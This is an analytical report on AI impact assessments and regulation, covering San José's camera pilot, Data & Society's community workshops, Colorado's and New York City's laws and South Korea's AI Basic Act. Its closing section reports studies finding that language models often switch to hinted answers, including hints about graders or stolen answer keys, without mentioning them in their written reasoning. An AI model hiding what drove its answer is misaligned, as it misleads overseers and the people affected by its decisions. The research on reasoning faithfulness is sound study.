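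Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps* reports that one company's software looked for litter, lines of parked RVs and unexpected objects such as a coffee maker on a dashboard. The city's chief information officer said the results would show outreach teams where to go. Mayor Matt Mahan said the city needed to know where the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them". In 2024 the council also agreed to develop new tow-away zones and a ban on RVs near schools, and a map of lived-in vehicles would be as useful to towing crews as to outreach teams.

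The planning form mostly covers risks other than those residents foresaw, such as theft of the footage, or software mistakes that leave potholes and rubbish on the street longer. It lists the risk that the software could mistake older cars in poorer areas for abandoned ones, but it doesn't cover what happens to people when the software correctly finds their home. The city answered the form's prompt about involving the people a system affects by naming two departments and some lawyers.

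The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* forbids using the footage to identify anyone or investigate their immigration status. The city must blur faces, addresses and number plates, or delete the footage, within a month. The police can't monitor the cameras but may ask for stored footage. These rules help protect privacy, but they don't prevent a vehicle from being towed, because a tow crew needs only its location.

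### How the lab consulted residents

The city's digital privacy office expected objections and was already working with Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which the institute launched in May 2023 to develop assessments based on the concerns of affected people. Data & Society thinks that the usual self-reported checklists leave out those people's experiences. The lab later turned 18 months of trials into a toolkit for city staff, companies and charities, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*. It has five main steps:

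1. Staff list the community organisations whose members the system could affect.
2. They send each organisation an invitation that explains the project.
3. At a first session, participants receive a consent form and learn what AI is, in a 90-minute lesson or a 45-minute exercise with ChatGPT.
4. At a second session, staff present the system and ask participants about their hopes, expectations and concerns.
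5. Staff record the results in a report template, publish the report and share it with the participants.

The toolkit's introduction, Data & Society's *Start Here*, recommends starting the assessment while the organisation is still defining the problem, though it also covers later stages, up to a "PR emergency". The aim is to find risks that staff haven't thought of, and the introduction states that the process "does not quantify" the changes a system causes.

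In San José, the lab heard mainly from residents who worked for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations representing homeless people. The lab's account, *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025), mentions no session with people who lived in vehicles, so the lab may have learned of their concerns only second-hand.

Many residents feared that the city would use the detections to penalise people instead of helping them find housing. They asked whether the purpose was enforcement, public safety or support. They also mentioned high rents and long shelter waiting lists, and questioned whether the city was doing enough to stop people losing their homes. The lab and the city intended this feedback to inform the pilot's findings before any wider use.

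### What changed the project

In 2024, while the assessment was still under way, The Guardian revealed the pilot on its front page. A local advocacy group called it dystopian. The city said it would reassess the project, then shifted its focus from lived-in vehicles and encampments to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese write that the article raised many of the same concerns as the assessment but was better at getting the city to respond.

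This account is believable, partly because it doesn't make the lab look good, but the change may have had other causes. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of the city's own report, San José removed encampments from the pilot because of privacy concerns and limited capacity. The software was also bad at finding lived-in vehicles. Its accuracy was 97 percent for potholes, 70 percent for RVs and only 12.5 percent for lived-in vehicles. The summary doesn't give the number of vehicles in the test, so 12.5 percent could mean one success in eight. The city might well have abandoned such a poor detector even without bad press.

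In the second phase, funded by a $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation, the system looks for obstructions in bike lanes and on pavements. In February 2025 the city held webinars for cycling groups and others with a direct interest, and in June it surveyed people at a street festival, according to Arias of US Ignite, a charity that advises the city. The feedback led the team to emphasise bike lanes more. The City of San José's press release *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still lists lived-in vehicles among the things the system was trained to spot. This probably describes the first phase, but a worried resident couldn't tell from the release that the city had stopped looking for lived-in vehicles.

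Some of the original risk remains even without that target. The Department of Transportation's summary notes concerns that the rubbish detector might mistake encampments for debris. Tami Rule, an RV resident whom Governing interviewed, keeps plastic bins of clothes and shoes stacked outside her vehicle. If the software reported them as illegal dumping, a crew might take them away. Survey respondents accepted AI on condition that humans oversee it, but a diagram in Arias's article shows a future process in which nobody needs to verify its detections. The city still lists abandoned vehicles among the obstructions it wants to remove, and it had warned in its own planning form about mistakes with older cars.

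San José also later found lived-in vehicles without AI. By November 2024, city staff had identified more than 900 oversized and lived-in vehicles over two months, and the transportation department was starting a programme to enforce parking rules against them, according to *San Jose launches pilot program to address oversized and lived-in vehicles*, a report by television station KRON4. Dropping the detector therefore didn't settle the residents' main question of whether the city would help people living in vehicles or tow the vehicles away.

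### Two chatbots with different problems

The lab's second pilot involved Zuzi, a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence. The South African charity Kwanele built it on GPT-4 to help survivors find legal help and apply for protection orders. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes two workshops held between November 2023 and February 2024. The 27 participants included eight social workers and service providers, six survivors, two police officers, and seven AI researchers and students.

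At the first workshop, participants wrote stories about "T", an invented survivor who turns to the chatbot. They worked out what T might ask, what a good answer would be and how a different answer could hurt her. This let survivors draw on their own experience without having to describe it. At the second workshop, they invented more characters and tried prompts on Zuzi itself.

They warned that an abuser might monitor T's phone, notice that she was using it more, or delete her conversations. Zuzi also told users not to share personal details and then asked for their location. One participant felt judged by probing questions that resembled a police interrogation. Others found the advice to "talk to someone you trust" condescending, because many survivors depend financially on their abuser and have nobody to turn to.

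The third pilot tested Zenith, a chatbot for tarot readings, astrology and stress management, made by a company that also runs paid psychic advice services. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) describes how 28 students at a private university in San Francisco tried its personas. They worried that people would come to depend on the chatbot instead of friends or professionals. They also asked who could see their conversations and what would happen if someone disclosed abuse. But they often felt more comfortable telling the chatbot private things than telling a stranger, which makes weak privacy protection more dangerous.

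| System | What a technical audit might measure | What participants added |
|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | Share of RVs correctly detected | A correct detection could cost someone their home |
| Zuzi | Accuracy of its legal information | An abuser could see that the survivor had asked for help |
| Zenith | Responses to prompts about self-harm | Ordinary, harmless conversations could become a habit that replaces friends |

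Data & Society's *Our Pilots* concludes that technical audits alone would have missed the most serious of these risks. That seems right for the phone, because testing the model's answers can't reveal that an abuser is in the room. But the lab doesn't report running a technical audit of any of the three systems for comparison. An ordinary test would probably have caught some of the other complaints, such as Zuzi's repetitive answers and its trouble with slang. And San José residents could not have learned through discussion alone that the detector was right about only 12.5 percent of lived-in vehicles.

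Neither the company nor the charity changed much. Kwanele promised clearer formatting, better definitions of abuse and a review of how Zuzi handles questions about particular regions. It discussed asking for less location data but didn't commit to it, and it made no formal changes during the assessment. Zenith's developer treated the workshops as user testing and planned to unlock new personas over time to keep people coming back, but its product manager valued the professional documentation of the risks for use in internal arguments.

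### Turning testimony into evidence

A regulator would find it hard to act on a report that residents are afraid of towing. It would need to know whether the harm occurred, how often, and whether the cameras contributed to it. That takes several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Example | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A man describes losing his medication when the city towed his RV | How common this is |
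| Counts | The number of lived-in vehicles towed in each district every month | Why the number rose |
| Incident records | The software's report, who checked it and what the crew did | Harm that nobody recorded |
| Baselines | Tows before the cameras, and in districts without them | What each tow did to the person |

Assessors should gather testimony before deciding what to count, because counting only tows would leave out some of the harm. Todd Langton, who runs a group that helps homeless people, told Governing that towing can separate people from their documents and medicines as well as their shelter.

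Suppose the city towed 120 lived-in vehicles in District 10 in the six months before it introduced the cameras, and 210 in the six months after. New tow-away zones came in at the same time, so the assessor also looks at a similar district without cameras, where tows rose from 132 to 180:

(210 − 120) − (180 − 132) = 42 extra tows

If the tows were independent of each other, the standard error would be √(120 + 210 + 132 + 180), or about 25. The 42 extra tows would be about 1.7 standard errors, which could still be due to chance. With a full year of data on each side and the same monthly rates, there would be 84 extra tows, or about 2.3 standard errors. A short pilot may record too few tows to provide this kind of evidence.

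Incident records could answer the question more directly. If 42 towing orders referred to a camera detection, nobody would have to infer the connection from totals. San José's rules for gunshot detectors are a partial model. The police must log the time, location and case number of every alert, and report false alarms and missed gunshots by location each year. The city also promises to investigate complaints. For the street cameras, it promised a report covering which objects the software identified well or badly, lessons learned, and any new privacy risks. A useful log would also record what the city did after each detection and what happened to the person affected.

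The city has to collect a baseline before the system starts, and it already knows how to do this when measuring benefits. For an earlier project that recorded video at one intersection, the City of San José's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2021) included a plan to count unsolved crimes before and after data collection began. On equity, it noted that public opinion was overwhelmingly positive and recommended keeping online comments open. The city could have counted police stops by neighbourhood before and after, too.

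Complaints make a poor baseline because people who fear towing or deportation have a strong reason not to call the city's 311 service line. Ala'a Kolkaila, a fellow working inside San José's city government, points out in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes* that 311 calls show where people report problems and may miss some communities' needs. A community organisation that these residents trust could keep its own log of dates and places, which a regulator could check against towing records. The city would also need to preserve the relevant images as soon as someone complains, because they could otherwise be deleted within a month under its privacy rules.

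A trial period without penalties would also help, because it lets a city see whom it would fine, and where, before anyone has to pay. Oakland's speed cameras issued only warnings for their first two months in 2026, according to the City of Oakland's *Oakland Speed Safety Cameras* (2026).

### Cost, representation and power

The toolkit asks for two 90-minute sessions with each organisation, plus interpreters, gift cards, childcare, food and a payment to the organisation. Suppose a city works with five organisations and spends $3,900 on each:

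5 × $3,900 = $19,500

That is 7.5 percent of the Toyota grant, not counting staff time, which may well cost more. This seems affordable for a project that could lead to people losing their homes, though perhaps not for every minor software purchase. According to the City of San José, its process requires an impact assessment only for medium- and high-risk proposals, and limiting community sessions in the same way would make sense.

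It's harder to decide who speaks for a community. The South African workshops were in English and included no children or rural survivors from outside Kwanele's network, although many of the scenarios involved children. In San José, students at one high school pressed the city to ban RVs near schools after people broke into buildings and left needles on lunch tables. They were residents too, and cycling groups had different priorities again.

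Participants don't have to be representative to find risks. One survivor who knows that abusers check phones is enough to justify a warning, whatever the other 26 people think. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, go further and question whether participation ever has to be representative, reach consensus or work at scale. Their argument is persuasive for discovering harms but weaker for decisions that set one group's interests against another's. Workshop participants can't decide between the students and the people in the RVs, so elected officials should make that choice publicly, after considering both accounts.

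Small workshops are also poorly suited to AI that companies build for millions of users. *Participatory AI* (2025) lists three conflicts from earlier research, and the lab's chatbot pilots illustrate all of them. Commercial developers centralise their work, so Kwanele could adjust Zuzi but had little influence over the design of GPT-4. Developers also define the public as a measurable market, such as Zenith's "Gen Z" users, while communities define themselves. Finally, developers value public input for improving the product, whereas advocates of participation think people should have a say even if it doesn't. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) says it's unclear how consulting people about one element of a system could extend to decisions about the purpose of a large language model.

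One reply is that companies spent enormous sums to make AI work at scale, and participation would need serious investment too. Permanent, paid community panels could apply what they learned from one system to the next. But more money wouldn't by itself give participants any power. *Participatory AI* cites research finding that most projects only inform or consult people, and *Power to the People?* (2022) describes a French poster from 1968 in which everyone participates and "they profit". The same complaint would apply to Zenith if the students were its unpaid testers.

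Young and Kneese accept that an assessment can't force anyone to act on its findings. They recommend reporting directly to senior officials, allowing more time, holding some sessions in public and working with journalists. City staff told them that an earlier public assessment could have addressed some of the concerns that appeared in The Guardian. But a lab that briefs reporters may lose the cooperation of the city or company whose system it needs to examine. A regulator could reduce that conflict by requiring the city or company to give the lab access and respond in writing to each finding.

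Journalists are still exposing similar projects elsewhere. In Dallas, the television station NBC 5 obtained records showing that the city had been testing AI cameras on rubbish trucks since April 2026. Residents and a councilmember objected to the "blight scores" that homes received, according to TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* (2026).

In *Gear Shift*, Young, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue that community input matters most before a government starts buying technology. In San José, that would have meant asking residents about people living in vehicles before asking companies to detect them. The residents' comments about rents and shelter waiting lists would then have answered the city's question, instead of falling outside the scope of a camera pilot.

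## Colorado's repealed impact assessments and New York City's missing audits

San José's staff chose to work with Data & Society, whereas Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required impact assessments from many private companies, including employers, lenders and landlords. It was the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026, before any company had to comply. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't require impact assessments.

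Nobody knows how well Colorado's assessments would have worked, but New York City has tried something similar. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to publish audits of certain hiring software, and researchers who looked for the audits found very few.

### What Colorado removed

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and write an impact assessment of each high-risk system every year, and again after a substantial change. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, performance and known limits. It also had to state whether the system created a foreseeable risk of discrimination and, if so, what the deployer had done about it.

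| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Every year | No |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Yes, including how it tested for discrimination | Yes, but no test results |
| Notice that a company uses the tool | Yes | Yes, and a public notice is enough |
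| Explanation of a refusal | The principal reasons | The decision and the tool's role in it |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |

An invented employer in Denver shows what an assessment might have caught. It receives 1,000 applications for a sales job, ranks them with a tool and interviews 38 people:

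| Applicants | Applied | Interviewed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 30 | 5 percent |
| 40 or over | 400 | 8 | 2 percent |

The adverse impact ratio is 0.4, and the gap between the two selection rates is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Under the new law, the employer can send all 962 rejected applicants an accurate letter without comparing those rates.

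Supporters of the 2024 act could argue from this that the company should have the duty to look for discrimination, because it has everyone's data. Discrimination was already illegal, but an applicant who suspects it has to find evidence before she can do much about it. An assessment would have put the evidence in writing, and the duty of care would have made it risky for the company to ignore. As an incentive, the act offered companies that met its requirements a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care.

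Companies would have assessed themselves, which was the act's weak point. The act let the attorney general demand an assessment but gave the public no right to read it, and it exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees. The Denver employer could have written a vague paragraph about fairness and filed it away, much as a European bank could with its FRIA. Still, an employer that has to write about discrimination every year seems more likely to calculate the two interview rates than one that doesn't.

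### What the developer must hand over

From January the developer of the ranking tool must give the employer five things:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data it used to train the tool, as far as it knows them
- the tool's known limitations and risks, and when not to use it
- instructions for using and monitoring the tool, and for human review of its output
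- the information the employer needs to write its letters to rejected applicants

The developer must also tell the employer about significant updates and keep its records for at least three years. It may withhold trade secrets but must say when it does.

The list is a basic form of system documentation, with no entry for accuracy or for results by group. It also covers only known limitations, so a developer that finds its tool ranks older people lower has a limitation to report, but one that never tested for this can honestly leave the entry blank. The 2024 act required developers to document how they had evaluated the system for discrimination, so a blank would have been conspicuous.

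Another part of the new law may still encourage some testing. If a rejected applicant sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the court divides fault between the tool's developer and the employer that deployed it. The developer can be liable if the employer used the tool as intended. Contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination are void, and Holland & Knight (2026) advised clients to check their AI contracts for them. A developer that can't shift its liability to customers has more reason to find out how its tool treats older applicants, although this incentive depends on applicants suing.

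### What the rejected applicant receives

The employer must tell applicants about the tool before using it, and a prominent notice beside the online application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain how she can use her other rights and request more information, such as the tool's name, its developer and the sources of her data.

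She can then ask for her personal data, correct factual mistakes in it and request a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and must consider the primary evidence (presumably her application) without simply deferring to the tool. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind the tool's output. In practice this means an explanation of the decision rather than of the tool's internal workings, and the developer doesn't have to reveal its source code or model weights.

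The employer has to provide reviews only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a tenth of the 962 rejected applicants ask for one and each review takes 15 minutes, the employer needs about 24 hours of work for a single vacancy, and it might well argue that three working days is too much. The right to correct data doesn't extend to scores or predictions, so an applicant can fix a wrong employment date but needs the human review to undo the low ranking that the date produced.

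More surprisingly, the statute doesn't explicitly require the employer to give reasons. "We rejected your application, and a ranking tool contributed to the decision" might satisfy the text. The attorney general's draft rules would fix this. Under the August version, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), companies would have to give specific principal reasons, and merely referring to internal policies wouldn't be enough. If a score was among the reasons, the company would have to disclose it and identify the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant a larger deposit because a tool scored her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to tell her the score and that it came from her rental history and credit score.

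Many of the people in the earlier examples would get less than this. The act exempts most healthcare organisations, so a hospital patient would generally receive only a broad notice that the hospital uses advanced technology. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant. Lenders can rely on the federal adverse action notice if it also covers what Colorado requires. The act also excludes fraud prevention technology, and that exclusion could well cover a model like Amsterdam's.

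### Why Colorado replaced the act

When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he later set up a working group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. Companies complained that the duties were unworkable and would burden small firms most. Legislators postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026 while the debate continued.

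In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's law and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, the administration argues that state rules on algorithmic discrimination threaten American competitiveness and force developers to take race and sex into account.

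In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the act, and the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side. It was the first time federal authorities had joined a challenge to a state AI law. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act for the time being. According to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the replacement was introduced on 1 May and signed on 14 May.

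The working group's proposal, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), is dated March, a month before xAI sued, so the dates don't support the conclusion that the lawsuit ended the impact assessments. The lawsuit and the approaching June deadline probably explain the new bill's speed better than its content. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the bill had broad support from both parties. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement.

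The case may still affect the new law. The court's order of 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*) also covers any replacement passed in the same session. It bars the attorney general from opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Read literally, the order could let companies break the new law from January until that date without ever being held accountable. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in early October.

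### The fight over the draft rules

The attorney general has to adopt rules on the letters and on applicants' rights by 1 January 2027, the day companies must start to comply. His office published a first draft on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a public hearing on 26 October.

The most important dispute is about which tools the law covers. It covers a tool only if the tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the October draft, the state would presume this whenever the decision-maker looked at the tool's output and the decision agreed with it. The company could rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that a person independently reviewed substantial information.

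The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that this confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues on its behalf that a careful recruiter would trigger the presumption just by correctly reaching the same conclusion as the tool. The Denver example partly supports this. The employer rejects 96 percent of applicants, so if the tool also recommends rejecting 96 percent, its recommendations will match about 96 percent of the recruiter's rejections even if the recruiter ignores them.

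Agreement is therefore weak evidence in hiring, where nearly everyone is rejected. But the presumption still seems right, because only the employer knows what its recruiter did with the ranking. Without the presumption, an employer could say that a human made every decision, and no outsider could show otherwise. If the recruiter did read the applications, then under the draft the employer can rebut the presumption with records made at the time, such as a short note on each file.

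The Chamber also opposes a duty to name each source of an applicant's data, such as a particular data broker, and would prefer that companies give only categories. But an applicant whose file contains a stranger's criminal record needs the name, because she can't tell from a category like "public records" where to send the correction. The Chamber's objection to the deadline is stronger. If a company doesn't hold the relevant data itself, the draft gives it 15 days to list every third party that does, which could be very hard for a firm whose vendor buys from several brokers.

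It also argues for keeping scores out of the data that people can request, because someone might use them to reconstruct the model. That risk is remote when each applicant sees only her own score, and she has a strong interest in knowing how a company rated her.

Other business groups complained about the timetable and conflicts with existing laws, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. The attorney general has said he'll focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber replies that this promise isn't binding and asks for a 12-month grace period after the final rules appear. It also complains that the state hasn't estimated publicly what the rules will cost companies. Anyone can request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a draft's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making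 Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. A lawyer for the privacy organisation EPIC testified at the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for the harm they cause.

### California keeps the assessment

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, but they require a risk assessment. The state's privacy agency finished the regulations in September 2025. A business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology for a significant decision about someone's job, loan, housing, education or healthcare. It must describe the purpose, the data, the benefits, the possible harms to people's privacy and the safeguards. The stated goal is to restrict or stop the processing if the risks outweigh the benefits, a test the EU's FRIA lacks.

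Businesses that were already doing this before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. From April 2028 they must send the agency a summary of their assessments and a signed statement that they carried them out. The agency can demand the full text. Businesses still assess themselves, and the assessment is mainly about privacy. The regulations list unlawful discrimination as one of several harms that a business may consider, so a company could write a complete assessment without comparing its interview rates by age.

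California also covers far fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two states:

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Those above thresholds for revenue or data, such as about $28 million a year | Any size, including nonprofits |
| Which tools | Those that decide without real human involvement | Those that materially influence a decision |
| Main right after a refusal | Information about how the tool reached its output | Correction and human review |
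| Opting out in advance | Yes, or a human appeal instead | No |

If the Denver employer moved to California, it could avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a qualified recruiter analyse each ranking alongside the application and giving that recruiter the power to disregard the ranking. That would be a good outcome if the recruiter actually did the analysis, but the employer would decide for itself whether the recruiter's involvement met the standard.

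One exemption in California could encourage testing. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses a tool solely to assess whether people can do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. To rely on this exemption, an employer needs some evidence that its tool works and doesn't discriminate.

### What New York City's audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower than either state's law, but it has been in force for over three years. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

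The audit consists of calculating the adverse impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the overall median.

The median can hide a large gap. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and the employer interviews the top 40:

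| | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 265 | 235 | 0.89 |
| Interviewed | 28 | 12 | 0.43 |

The published audit would show 0.89, which looks reassuring. The women who applied would care more about the second row, but the city's rules don't require the audit to include it for a tool that only gives scores.

The audit doesn't cover age or disability either, so the Denver employer's tool could be audited without anyone noticing how it treats applicants over 40. It also doesn't examine whether the scores predict who will do the job well. The auditor can use data from other employers that have the same tool. This helps a small firm with few applicants, but the data may not reflect the firm's own jobs. The law sets no pass mark, so it doesn't stop an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.43 from using the tool.

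### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

Many employers without a published audit may still be complying with the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that treats the tool's ranking as one of several equal criteria doesn't need an audit, and neither does one that uses no such software. These employers don't have to publish an explanation, so outsiders can't tell them apart from employers that are breaking the law.

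The 18 audits are consistent with almost any level of compliance. If 5 percent of the 391 employers used a covered tool, about 20 needed an audit:

18 / 20 = 90 percent

If half of them did, about 196 needed one:

18 / 196 = 9 percent

The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count missing audits, but they couldn't tell how many of them should have existed.

Nearly all the audits they did find reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but the published audits may also be skewed toward good results. An employer that gets a bad result has a good reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool, since a published ratio of 0.43 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

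In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by interviewing 16 people who worked with the law. They found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. The interviewees were few and not a random sample, but they had seen employers make decisions that the students could not observe.

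A small change would make a missing audit much more informative. The city could require every large employer that screens applicants with software to publish either an audit or a sentence explaining why its tool isn't covered. An employer that published neither would then be in breach, and an inspector could check whether a published explanation was true.

### The city's own checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had done no better than the researchers, even though regulators can ask employers questions that students can't. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller reviewed July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance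 checks.

The Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the department had looked at. The department had found one potential breach and the auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate. Because both teams looked at the same companies, the difference strongly suggests that the department had checked less carefully. The figures don't show what share of the city's employers break the law, since the breaches were only potential and the 32 companies weren't necessarily typical.

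According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. It therefore depended largely on employers to reveal that the law applied to them. Complaints couldn't make up for this, because applicants often didn't know that software had screened them. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

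Colorado's attorney general will face the same difficulty with very little money. Only he can enforce the new law, because it gives rejected applicants no right to sue over a missing letter. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix the problem first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two days a week.

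Those two days will have to cover employers, landlords, lenders and colleges across the state. The presumption in the draft rules would help only after an investigation has started, when the company would have to show that its tool didn't matter. If the Denver employer decides that its ranking tool isn't covered, it will post no notice and send no letters, so its 962 rejected applicants will have no reason to complain.

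## How far language models in sensitive decisions can be explained

Colorado's new law requires a company to describe a decision and the tool's role in it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, fully in force since 22 January 2026, goes further by requiring companies to plan how to explain, as far as is technically feasible, the results of "high-impact" AI, the main criteria behind those results and the data used in training. All of this is feasible for a scorecard, but it is much less clear what is feasible for a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word.

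A welfare office might give a language model a twelve-page benefit claim and ask for a half-page summary, which an officer reads before deciding the claim. A bank might give the same model a loan file and ask it to draft a decision with reasons. The model picks each word partly at random, so the same file can produce a different summary or decision on the next run.

### What the Korean law requires

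The wording leaves it unclear how much of the duty is limited to what is technically feasible. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, translates the duty as a plan to explain "the final results derived by the AI to the extent technically feasible", followed by the main criteria and an overview of the training data. In this translation, the limit seems to apply only to the results. The law firm Baker Botts applies it to the whole plan, which would let a company say that it can't feasibly identify the criteria either.

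The developer can write an overview of the training data, but a claimant would learn nothing about her claim from it. The criteria the model used are harder to explain. The welfare office can instruct the model to mention any condition that limits walking, and can show that instruction to anyone who asks. But this doesn't prove that the model followed the instruction, or that nothing else in the file affected the summary.

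Both examples look like high-impact AI under the statute. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, lists loan assessments and decisions about eligibility for public services. The Ministry of Science and ICT has since narrowed the category through guidelines. According to Park, the guidelines cover certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects, but only certain fully automated decisions in public services. The bank's draft might therefore count, but the benefit summary probably wouldn't, because an officer makes the decision.

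Even if the bank's system counts, the applicant may not get the explanation. The Act protects "users", and the ministry interprets this to include a company that uses AI in its own work. The developer would therefore owe its explanation to the bank. The guidelines recommend that companies also consider the people a system affects, but Park finds no basis for this in the Act outside the article on impact assessments. Under that article, companies need only "endeavor" to assess effects on people's rights, and they face no penalty if they don't.

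Park is a scholar of this dispute but also a participant in it, because he helped draft proposals to amend the Act. Still, the odd result follows directly from the ministry's definitions, and a presidential council has also called for amendments. There has been little enforcement to test any of this. Fines go up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm.

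### What the model writes about its own decision

The easiest explanation to obtain is the one the model writes itself. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a bank could file this reasoning as its record of why it refused a loan. The record explains the refusal only if it includes whatever actually changed the model's answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

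Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. They answered 498 questions with and without six kinds of hint, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The share ranged from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best, and bigger models were not reliably better. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

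| Hint | Share of switched answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 percent |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 percent |
| Data tags mark this answer as correct | 69.9 percent |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 percent |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 percent |

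The first two rows are the most worrying for a welfare office, because a renewal file often contains last year's decision and may contain a note from a senior colleague who thinks the claim is weak. The percentages come from exam questions and may not carry over to benefit claims. But it would be risky to assume that a model's explanation will mention an earlier refusal whenever the model has relied on it.

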